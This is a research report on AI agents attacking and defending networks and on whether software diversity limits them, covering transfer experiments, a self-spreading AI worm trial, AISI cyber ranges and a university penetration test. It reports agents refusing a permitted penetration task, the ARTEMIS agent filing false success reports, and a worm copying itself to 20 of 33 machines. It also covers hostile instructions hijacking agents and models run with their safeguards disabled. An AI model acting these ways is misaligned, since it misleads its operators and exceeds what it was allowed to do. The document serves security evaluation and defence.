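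Such weaknesses would be harder to find and fix than the flaw in Log4j. A company can search its products for Log4j by name, and one repair from Log4j's developers fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Two programs with the same AI-written mistake may have no file in common, so somebody has to find and repair each one separately. A vulnerability database may also list them as unrelated flaws, in which case studies of shared flaws like the one by Garcia and colleagues would overstate how diverse the products are. An attacking agent that has learned to recognise the mistake could look for it everywhere.

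*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, describes broader evidence that language models make the same errors. In a study of more than 350 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were most strongly correlated among the largest and most accurate models, and they were also correlated between models from different companies.

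Two models that picked their wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. The sixty per cent figure is well above that, but some of the excess may come from wrong answers that are tempting to anybody, as Knight and Leveson found with human programmers. Training on similar data is another likely cause, as it was for the image classifiers that learned from one teacher model.

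The figure does not directly measure the risk in a security system, either. An AI defender often has to decide only whether an event is an attack. With two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the risk depends on how often they are wrong about the same event. Suppose two defenders each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of each defender's misses are the same difficult attacks, at least 5% get past both, and the second defender is much less useful than it seems. Gradient Institute points out that the people in charge may not notice, because two models that share a blind spot look like two models that have confirmed each other's work. It recommends adding different kinds of checks, such as human review or fixed rules.

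Agents add another shared layer. Many developers build them on a framework, ready-made code that connects a language model to its tools and manages its memory. A flaw in a popular framework would be in every agent built with it, much as the Log4j flaw was in many products. Agents on different frameworks can still share a model, and Gradient Institute warns that a single hostile instruction could then make all of them fail at once. If each of the hundred accounting offices had an agent that read its incoming invoices, one misleading invoice might work in every office, whatever file server it ran.

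Uniformity could also help defenders if attackers rely on a few models. A decoy that fools one attacking agent would probably fool others built on the same model, so defenders could reuse it in many offices. Roh and colleagues' planted deception worked against agents on two different models, so the agents may not even need to share a model. But an attacker whose agent is repeatedly fooled can switch to another model much more easily than an office can replace its software.

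## Experiments that move AI agents to unfamiliar networks

In a transfer experiment, researchers let an agent attack or defend a network, change one feature of that network and run the agent again. The task and the flaws stay the same, so a fall in performance larger than chance would produce must come from the changed feature. This isolates the effect of shared software much better than records of worms and outages can, because the victims in those records also differed in other ways.

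The size of that drop, the transfer gap, means little without the two success rates. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time on both networks has no transfer gap but is of little use to an attacker.

### Renumbering a network

Lukáš and colleagues ran their address experiment in NetSecGame, a simulator of a small company network with five office machines, five servers and the attacker's outside server. The agent starts on a random office machine. It must find a particular piece of data, take over the server that holds it and send the data out within 100 steps. It knows only about the machines it has discovered, and a firewall lets the office machines reach only three of the servers.

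The researchers made six versions of this network that differed only in their addresses. They trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth. An agent that picked at random from the available actions won 6% of the time on the sixth version.

DDQN had the largest reported fall in win rate. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It won every attack on the five training networks and none on the new one. But a later analysis of the agent's behaviour in the same paper contradicts the first figure, putting its win rate on a familiar network at zero, so the size of the fall is doubtful. There is still direct evidence that addresses were a problem for the agent.

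DDQN uses a text encoder to turn a description of the network into a list of numbers, and learns from those numbers. When the researchers encoded the same situations under four different address ranges, the lists formed four separate clusters, so what the agent had learned about a situation under one range helped it little in the same situation under another.

Directions such as "go to number 14, then number 32" have the same weakness, because they stop working once the street is renumbered, while "go to the post office, then the bank" still works.

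The most successful trained agent, called the "conceptual" agent, replaces each machine's address with a description, such as whether the attacker controls the machine and which services it offers. The agent learns which descriptions to act on, then translates its choice back into an address to carry out the action. It won about 66% of its attacks on the new network, averaged over 100 repetitions. When several machines fit the same description, it usually picks one at random, which can waste steps.

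Four of the agent's five training runs had reached a 95% win rate, so it still seems to have lost about 30 percentage points. This drop is odd because the agent never learns from addresses. Training stopped as soon as a run reached 95%, so part of the earlier score may have been luck.

Removing addresses was not enough by itself. Another reinforcement learner, DQN, described each possible action with twelve numbers, such as how many services the target offered, and none was an address. Its two versions won only 2% to 3% of attacks on the new network, while versions trained and tested on a single network won 25% and 35%. Lukáš and colleagues attribute the difference to renumbering, but the versions that did worse had also trained on five networks instead of one. In the analysis of behaviour, the simpler version did about as badly on a familiar network as on the new one, so it had probably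 not learned the task well enough for the addresses to matter.

### Practice on the target

Two agents used meta-learning, which looks for a starting point that lets a learner adapt quickly to a new task. Unlike the others, they could keep learning on the sixth network before the researchers scored them. One, MAML, made 150 practice attacks there and then won 40% of 350 scored attacks. The other, Reptile, uses a simpler training method and won less than 3%, which is worse than random choice.

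MAML used the same twelve numbers as DQN, so its better result probably came from its training method and its 150 practice attacks. A real attacker would rarely get that much practice. If each practice attack had a 5% chance of detection, the attacker would get through all 150 undetected only about once in 2,200 tries. An attacker could avoid this risk by practising on a copy of the network, but would first have to know enough about the network to build one.

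### A language model without training on the game

The best result came from an agent with no training in NetSecGame. This agent, called ReAct after its prompting method, ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. Its prompt contained the rules, examples of valid actions, the current state of the network and the results of its last ten actions. At each step the model analysed the situation and then chose an action.

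The agent won 250 of 263 attacks on the sixth network, taking 28 steps on average when it won. In twelve of the thirteen losses, it kept proposing invalid actions until it reached a limit. No version of the network was familiar to the agent, so its 95% success rate does not measure a transfer gap. Its results varied considerably among the other five networks, even though those networks differed only in their addresses.

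A cheaper hybrid, LLM-BERT, used the language model for analysis and smaller models, trained on ReAct's earlier choices, to choose actions. It won 52.2% of attacks on a familiar network and 51.6% on the new one, but its wins took 13 steps on the familiar network and 29 on the new one. Renumbering slowed this agent without stopping it, as the weak hypothesis predicts. The extra steps would help a defender who was watching, but NetSecGame had no active defender in these tests.

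The agents also differed in what they knew beforehand and how much computation they used.

| Agent | Main advantages | Cost per decision | Wins on the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | Low | 6% |
| DQN | Hand-made features | Low | 2–3% |
| DDQN | Ready-made text encoder, list of every action in the game | Medium | 0% |
| Reptile | Hand-made features, practice on the new network | Medium | 3% |
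| MAML | Hand-made features, practice on the new network | Medium to high | 40% |
| LLM-BERT | Language model, smaller models trained on ReAct's choices | High | 52% |
| Conceptual | Hand-written rules for describing machines and skipping useless actions | Low to medium | 66% |
| ReAct | Language model, detailed prompt | High | 95% |

Lukáš and colleagues warn against crediting any single component for these differences. The conceptual agent, for example, benefited both from ignoring addresses and from rules that excluded repeated or impossible actions. It also needed 331,000 training attacks, while ReAct needed none only because OpenAI had already trained its model on a great deal of text. The cost ratings are rough judgements, not based on measured prices or computing time.

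The experiment used one new set of addresses and one network layout, so the exact percentages may differ on other networks. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that unfamiliar addresses alone will not keep a language-model agent out. A moving-target defence that changed addresses during the attack would be a harder test.

### Changing the code around a flaw

The same design can test whether language models depend on familiar-looking software. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) started with sixteen small security exercises written in Python. Each one hides a secret text, the "flag", that an agent can recover by exploiting a weakness or working out how the program hides it. A tool then rewrote each program in 23 ways that left its behaviour and the solution unchanged. Thirteen configurations of nine models, all released between June and December 2025, tried every version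 five times.

| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Useless loops | 88.5% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| The same combination, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Compression and encryption by a separate tool | 28.4% |

New names made almost no difference, much as new addresses made little difference to ReAct. The models had more trouble when the useful code was surrounded by irrelevant code. They used nearly twice as many commands on the combined version as on the originals, many of them to search for the useful code.

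The 28.4% success rate on compressed programs overstates how well the models handled unreadable code. In three of the sixteen exercises, the agent only had to run the program, without reading its code. If the models always solved those three, their success rate on the other thirteen was about 12%.

About 98% of failures happened because the model used up its allowance of 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Wrong answers caused about 1%. In one failed attempt at a compressed program, a model identified the compression but made a typo in its decompression script, then used much of its allowance on other approaches before it fixed the script.

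These rewrites reduced the number of programs the models could solve on a fixed budget. Honarvar and colleagues did not test larger budgets because of the cost, so the experiment leaves open how many more programs the models would have solved with one. They also chose exercises that earlier models could already solve, so the results concern easy problems made harder to read. Offices do not usually scramble their software this way, and an attacker often sees how a program behaves without seeing its code.

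### Moving an agent between simulators

Unlike renumbering, moving an agent to a different simulator changes the form of its inputs and available actions, even when the task is similar. One simulator may describe a machine with a few facts and offer a single "exploit" action, while another may give hundreds of numbers and separate actions for each flaw.

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to carry out attacks in a simulator called CyberWheel, then moved it to other simulators without retraining. They wrote a translator for each simulator that describes every machine by how far the attack on it has progressed, such as whether the attacker has discovered it or controls it. The agent chooses a machine on which to advance the attack, and the translator turns that choice into an action the simulator accepts.

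Translated descriptions can still differ, because machines might be much easier to discover in one simulator than in another. The researchers therefore added an encoder, a small neural network that converts descriptions from both simulators into a common form. They trained the encoder against a second network that tried to tell which simulator a description came from, until the second network could only guess. This training needed observations from random actions in both simulators, but no successful attacks.

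| Agent | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Not reported | 0.2% |
| Learner without translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Learner with translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Learner with translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The translator alone raised the win rate from 13.5% to 47.4%. Adding the encoder did not improve the agent's performance in NetSecGame, but it cut the transfer gap from about 52 points to 15 because the agent did much worse in CyberWheel, where it had trained. The paper presents the smaller gap as evidence of better transfer. The NetSecGame attacks were limited to 25 steps, so these results are not comparable with those of Lukáš and colleagues.

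The encoder was essential in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that describes networks very differently. The agent had to take over eight machines in a chain. It won all 20 of its attacks with the encoder and none of 20 with only the translator. Without the encoder, the agent received the right number of inputs, but they did not mean what they had meant in training, and it almost always chose to do nothing.

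Twenty attacks on one simple chain are weak evidence that the method would work on networks with branching routes. The transfer "without retraining" also took a good deal of preparation, because people who knew both simulators had to write the translators and the encoder needed data from the target. A language-model agent can do part of this work during an attack by reading a description and picking from the available actions, as ReAct did.

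An attacker usually knows only part of a real network. To approximate this, Saika and colleagues used NASim, a simulator that can also run its networks as real software on virtual machines. They measured how much each agent's mix of action types differed from that of an agent made for NASim, with zero meaning an identical mix. The translated agents scored about 0.09 and the untranslated agent 0.11.

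This is weak evidence of success, because two agents can use the same mix of actions in a different order or on different machines. The comparison covers winning attacks and omits the share of attacks that won. The researchers left full results on the virtual machines for later work, so the study does not measure how much partial knowledge of a network reduces the number of wins. Success fell by about half between CyberWheel and NetSecGame even though the researchers knew both simulators fully, and a partly known network would probably be harder. The researchers also expect problems from exploits that do not match the installed version, delayed information about whether an action worked, and services that respond differently from one attempt to the next.

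### One attack in three log formats

The *ARENA* experiment tested defenders and changed how they saw the attack. Barbieri and colleagues listed eleven events for a simulated ransomware intrusion. Five were stages of the attack, from a deceptive email to communication with the attacker's server. Three were unrelated background events, and three were legitimate activities that resembled attack stages.

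They recorded the same list in three log formats. The Elastic and Splunk formats name and organise their fields differently, but both keep the facts about an event together. The osquery format splits a program and its network connection into separate rows, but a defender can match them using an identifying number that appears in both.

Only the simpler of the two rule-based defenders lost track of programs in osquery, because it read each row separately. It still noticed all five stages, for a detection score of 1.00. But its attribution score, the share of stages it both noticed and traced correctly, fell from 1.00 to 0.60 because it could not trace the move to another machine or the communication with the attacker's server.

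This comparison identifies the cause well because the evidence was present in all three formats and adding one ability recovered all of the lost performance. A test that counted only detections would have missed the problem. In a real incident, the defender would know that an intruder had moved to another machine but not which program to stop.

Both rule-based defenders also flagged the three legitimate activities, so only five of their eight alarms were correct. Repeating those activities up to four times lowered the share of correct alarms to 29% but did not change the loss of attribution in osquery. False alarms were therefore a separate problem from the change of format.

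*ARENA* sorts failures into four categories:

- A schema failure is a report that does not follow the required form.
- A grounding failure is a report that names the wrong program or machine, or one that the evidence does not support.
- Budget exhaustion means that the defender used more queries or text than its allowance.
- A policy violation is a planned response that breaks the organisation's rules, such as isolating an important server before anyone has collected evidence from it.

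The two lost programs were grounding failures. The osquery version also had sixteen rows, while the others had eleven records each, so both rule-based defenders exceeded their reading allowance. A larger allowance removed the budget failures but did not help the simpler defender find the missing programs. The categories are useful because a defender that cannot match rows needs better instructions or code, while one that runs out of budget may only need a larger allowance.

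In the single run with Claude Opus 4.8, detection and attribution scores both fell from 1.00 to 0.20 in osquery. The missing link between rows cannot fully explain this drop, because the simpler rule-based defender lacked the same link and still noticed every stage. Opus also exceeded its reading allowance, but so did both rule-based defenders.

One run shows that a capable model can fail this way, but it would take repeated runs to measure how often it does. The five stages are not five independent trials, since one early misreading could have caused all four misses. The experiment also did not test whether a short explanation of the format would have fixed the problem, which an organisation would want to know before replacing the model.

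Log formats change often. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) reports that Google's security service maintains about 1,000 parsers, programs that translate logs into a standard form, and releases more than 200 updates to them each month. A company that uses products from several vendors needs more parsers, and a defending agent may depend on all of them.

### Trained defenders on a larger network

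Reinforcement learning agents that defend networks have had much the same trouble with unfamiliar networks as agents that attack networks. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, notes that many defensive agents need retraining when a network's size or layout changes. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best entries in one simulated defence contest as very good at their exact task but very brittle.

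Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tried to avoid this by leaving out machine names. Their defenders saw each machine's type and its connections to other machines, much as the conceptual attacker did. The defenders trained in a simulator and then defended a cyber range of 37 virtual machines running Windows or Linux against an automated attacker. They could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

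Between runs, the researchers varied which machines were on the network, the attacker's strategy, and whether simulated office workers were present. The attacker's strategy had the largest effect. The simulated workers also made a difference in most comparisons, because their ordinary activity set off false alarms. Removing machines made no significant difference, but this was a mild test because the only machines that could be removed were three outside the attacker's most direct route.

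The table gives the average total cost of damage and disruption when the office workers were present. The direct attacker headed for the payroll server, and the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Learner trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rules | 9,525 | 12,157 |
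| Learner trained without them | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Only five people took part, but they did far better than any automated defender because they mostly ignored false alarms. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to a lower penalty than using any of the automated defenders, which shut down or isolated too many healthy machines. Adding a small rate of false and missed alerts to the training more than halved one learner's penalty in that case, but it was still about twice as high as the people's.

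These defenders were not language models, so the results are only weak evidence of how a current language-model agent would perform. They do suggest that differences between offices in the number of machines may matter less than differences in what the staff do each day.

### What simulated networks leave out

In November 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and its partners held a workshop for 25 specialists on training environments for cyber defence. The workshop report, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), warns that an agent can learn quirks of a simulator that do not exist on a real network. Some simulators supply "magic" observations, such as a label that marks every compromised machine. Many make attackers and defenders take turns, but a real attacker can act at any time, even while the defender is waiting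 for a scan to finish. Simulated attackers also tend to follow a fixed strategy, and a defender can learn to beat it without learning to stop attackers who use other strategies.

Nyberg and colleagues ran into several problems of this kind when they moved to the cyber range. In an early version, simulated office workers turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Isolating a machine also cut off its logs, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. Commands sometimes failed because a queue was full. For some time the attacking program was faulty and did very little. The researchers mistook this for good defence until they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing.

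These complications are ordinary, and real offices have many more of them. They could hurt attackers as well as defenders. An agent that expects every command to report success or failure immediately may waste effort when a server is only slow. NetSecGame has just eleven machines, so an attacker is unlikely to get lost, and ReAct's 95% may overstate how well it would do on a large company's network. On the other hand, gpt-oss-120b is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

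The attack experiments also guaranteed that a way in existed. Renumbered networks kept their vulnerable services, and rewritten programs kept their solutions. Keeping them was necessary to measure the effect of addresses or code layout, but it limited the experiments mostly to testing differences in configuration and presentation. None measured how often an agent finds a different flaw in a rival vendor's product, and the strong hypothesis largely depends on that rate.

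## Trials of AI attack agents on mixed networks

The transfer experiments changed one feature of a small network at a time, but an intruder in a real company meets many differences at once. Three sets of trials come closer to that. Guan and colleagues ran their AI-driven worm on a mixed network of their own, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on long attacks against simulated companies, and American researchers tested agents and professional hackers on a university's working network.

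None of these trials compared a varied network with a uniform one of the same size, so they cannot measure how much protection variety gives. They do record which kinds of machine the agents had trouble with.

### An adaptive worm on 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which ran Linux, Windows or the software of small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one flaw in each machine, chosen from published lists of common weaknesses. The worm's language model was free to download and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each of the 15 runs started with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human help.

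On average, the worm correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 of the 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm identified. The paper's figure for successful copies, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

On average, the worm failed to identify the flaw on about 1.7 machines. On another 8.2 it identified the flaw but never gained full control, and on 2.7 it gained control but could not start a working copy of itself. It had therefore found the flaw on nearly nine in ten of the machines it failed to spread to.

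Results varied with the kind of target. The rates below are averages over machines, not over attempts.

| Kind of attack | Flaw identified | Full control gained |
|---|---|---|
| From a limited account, outside Windows | 94% | 72% |
| On a network service | 87% | 63% |
| With passwords | 81% | 34–49% |
| From a limited account on Windows | 77% | 34–49% |
| On a web application | 74% | 34–49% |

The worm usually identified the flaws in an unfamiliar machine but was much less reliable at exploiting them. The two rows on limited accounts come closest to a comparison of operating systems, and there the worm's success rate was at least 23 percentage points lower on Windows. The Windows machines also had different flaws, so the operating system may not account for the whole difference.

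Guan and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the model's training. Linux services dominate the exercises that developers use to test and improve hacking agents. Most written advice on running Windows assumes a person clicking through menus, so the model had to turn it into typed commands, and it struggled to read the replies. Every web application has its own structure, and the model often invented pages that did not exist. Password attacks depended on whether the worm had already found the right password on another machine.

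In about two thirds of the failed attempts to gain control, the model found the flaw and chose a suitable approach but made errors in the attack code. These failures were due more to the small model's weakness than to the network's strength, and better models should make fewer such errors. An office that relied on Windows being difficult for agents would not be protected for long.

### Retries and their limits

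Only 44% of all attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but when one copy of the worm failed, other copies tried the same machine from a fresh start. If attempts were independent, a 34% chance of success on each would give a 92% chance of at least one success in six. Software diversity would then slow the attacker but do little else, as the weak hypothesis predicts.

An attacker can retry this freely only when nobody is monitoring the network. By the earlier formula for attempts and detection, if a defender noticed one attempt in five, an attacker with a 34% success rate per attempt would have a 72% chance of getting in, and an attacker with a 72% success rate per attempt would have a 93% chance.

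It is harder to explain why the worm failed to exploit about eight machines whose flaws it had identified. Some may have been beyond the model's abilities however often it tried, as the strong hypothesis requires. The worm may have reached others too late to try them more than once or twice. The spread slowed over the week as the harder machines remained, but it had not clearly stopped, so seven-day runs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

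Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the worm published information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), a higher success rate than it had overall. An unusual program may be absent from a model's training data, but this doesn't protect its users much once the agent can read a description of the flaw.

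The design strongly favoured the worm because every machine had a flaw and the network had no antivirus program, active firewall or other defence. If only one machine in ten had had a usable flaw, the same 70% success rate would have let the worm reach 7% of the machines, and its copies would have spent most of their time attacking machines they could not enter. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find scattered targets on a mostly secure network. They expect it to reach far fewer machines on a network divided into segments.

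The trial may also overstate the worm's speed. A shared pool of processors ran the language model for all the copies, so the worm never had to wait for a captured machine to do this work. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured processor in 69% of 32 attempts.

The worm's design also limited it, because the researchers gave it no means of hiding and it left regular traces that a monitoring system could look for. A criminal would try to hide the worm and could also use a stronger model.

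### Long attacks on simulated companies

AISI's cyber ranges differ from the worm trial because the agent has to complete a chain of steps to reach one goal, whereas a worm can skip a difficult machine and go on to the next. Small improvements in reliability at each step can therefore produce large jumps in the results. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time, with no second chances, would finish a chain of 32 steps 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time.

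The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI planted the weaknesses in both ranges, and neither has defenders or penalizes the agent for setting off alarms.

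The table combines AISI's published results for these two ranges and a harder one, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Result | Tokens or cost per attempt | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | 1.7 of 32 steps on average | 10 million tokens | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 of 32 steps on average | 10 million tokens | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
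| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs | Median $429 | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs | Median $168, 73 million tokens | Automated only |

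The first two rows cover only 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026. Over the same period, AISI found that raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed more money but no extra skill to get this improvement. The Mythos results come from a later version of the model than the one AISI first tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that performance would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens.

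Attackers who cannot get the leading models, or who want one that no company can monitor or withdraw, have to use models that anyone can download. AISI estimated that in mid-2026 these generally trailed the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. NIST found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus.

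### A range with no planted route

The newest result is more relevant to diversity because the test network was not guaranteed to have a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company's network that had no deliberately planted route. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

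Zero Energy has separate corporate, management and research divisions, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections such as signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated software that guards individual machines. The agents received the goal and no hints. They formed and tested hypotheses about the services they found, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges.

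GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model cost about 40% as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. It had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Stronger security thus kept out a model that could cope with a weakly defended network. But OpenAI had released that model only in July, and its successors broke in every time in AISI's autumn tests. AISI also thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

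This is the best evidence so far that defenders can't count on an agent giving up when the expected flaw is missing, but it comes from only one network, Zero Energy. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate there as low as about 78%, and they can't be used to estimate how many other companies' networks the same model could enter.

Zero Energy also had weaknesses that a well-run company might not have. Its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the router let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that they effectively began with a foothold.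 In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that begin with a foothold.

AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results reflect the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. It regards the results as a minimum, since the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

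An attack costing $168 is trivial for a spy interested in one research company, but less so for a criminal choosing among small offices. At that price, attacking a hundred offices would cost $16,800, including those where the agent found nothing worth taking. Small offices are usually less secure than Zero Energy and should cost less to attack, but nobody has measured how much less.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

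An earlier trial, with weaker models, used the most realistic network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial conducted, with permission, on the computer science networks of a large research university. These had about 8,000 machines in 12 segments. Most ran Unix-type systems such as Linux, alongside a few Windows machines and many kinds of small device. The mix of systems had arisen naturally, the flaws were real, and people were using the systems during the trial.

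The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each, gave each a student-level account, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a system they had designed for long security tests. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and one combining several companies' models. A scoring system rewarded technically difficult and serious findings.

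The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, and nine of its 11 reports were valid (82%). The top professional submitted 13 reports, all valid, but had prepared a good deal before the official start. The GPT-5 version came seventh, with six valid reports out of 11. The paper's headline claim that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals is therefore true only of the version with several models, which would have come third if ranked by the number of valid findings alone.

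The existing agents did worse. Two refused the task, one stalled early and found nothing, and the others mostly reported problems that an ordinary scanning program can find. Some of these agents used the same models as ARTEMIS, so the software around a model made a large difference on this network.

False reports were a clear weakness of the agents. Seven of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password, got a normal response from the website, and reported that the password had worked. The site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. For an attacker, such mistakes waste time and create extra activity for defenders to notice.

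### How one flaw looks on two machines

Graphical interfaces caused a more serious failure for ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found a major flaw on a Windows machine, which they could control through a web page designed for a mouse and screen. ARTEMIS examined the same page, reported some minor faults and moved on. It found the major flaw only in later tests, after the researchers had directed it to the machine.

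Six professionals found a flaw in a management server that had a modern web page. An older server had the same flaw, but the professionals gave up on it because its encryption was out of date and current browsers refused to open its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS used text commands instead of a browser, and both got into the older server.

These two cases show that whether a difference protects a machine depends on the attacker's tools, so counting differences between machines can mislead. The outdated encryption, an accidental difference in configuration, protected the older server from every human tester but from neither version of the agent. The graphical page protected the Windows machine from the agent but not from human testers. An organisation that used human testers to learn which differences protected it could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about agents. Agents have become better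 at using graphical interfaces since 2025, so the graphical page may no longer protect the Windows machine from them.

ARTEMIS seems to have had more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four flaws that it had missed and professionals had found, it found each one at least once. The worm identified most flaws but often failed to exploit them. Its smaller model and the different setting both help explain this difference. The worm hardly had to search because all 33 machines it met had flaws, while ARTEMIS had to decide where to look among 8,000 machines and when to move on. ARTEMIS often reported the first flaw it found on a machine and missed a worse one.

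Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none found more than 13 alone, and most flaws were found by only one or two of them. Agents are cheap enough to repeat the search many times. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the version with several models cost $59, compared with $60 for a professional. Repeated runs might cover much more of the network, unless the same model misses the same flaws each time.

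### How realistic the trials were

| Feature | Worm network | Zero Energy | University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 33 machines | Smaller than most company networks | About 8,000 machines |
| Source of variety | Researchers' choice | Designers' choice | Years of ordinary use |
| Flaws | Planted on every machine | None planted on purpose | Whatever existed |
| Defences | None | Automated, no security team | Normal, but staff approved blocked actions |
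| Real users | No | No | Yes |
| Measure of success | Share of machines taken over | Control of one division | Valid flaws reported |
| Repetition | 15 runs | 12 runs with the newest model | One run of each ARTEMIS version |

The university network is the best guide to what an agent would encounter in practice, because it is the only one whose variety nobody designed. But each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and its score counted reports rather than machines taken over. Nobody knows how many of the 8,000 machines had a serious flaw, so the agent's reach cannot be calculated from the trial. Only the worm trial measured the share of machines taken over, and its network was the least realistic.

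Zero Energy was more realistic than either in one respect, because specialists had tried to secure every part of it. In other respects it was unusually simple, with no cloud services, which most companies now depend on, and none of the old or forgotten equipment that builds up in a real office. This gave the agents fewer ways in, but also less to sort through. AISI has also tried models on a staging copy of its own cloud platform, which is closer to a working system. In two weeks its staff used them to find and fix several real problems. The exercise tested how models could help defenders and did not include a complete attack.

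None of the three designs included people or AI systems trying to stop the agent, and this probably affects the results more than any difference between the designs. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders sharply reduced attackers' success. At the university, the technical staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The university's ordinary monitoring had therefore noticed some of the testers' activity, and an uninvited agent would have had to get past it.

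## Agents at ordinary computer work, in benchmarks and in use

Nobody tries to stop an agent that fixes a bug, edits a map or books a meeting, so if it does worse after a change of software, defenders cannot be the cause. Ordinary work therefore shows the effect of software differences alone more clearly than the security trials can.

Office agents are still an imperfect comparison for attackers. Unlike an intruder, an office agent normally has a valid account and instructions from somebody who wants it to succeed. But it must complete one particular task correctly, while an intruder can often choose among several ways in.

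### What a benchmark keeps constant

Agents' scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, have risen fast. SWE-bench asks agents to repair real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of these tasks in early tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, the best systems passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that operate a computer as a person does have in some cases outperformed people.

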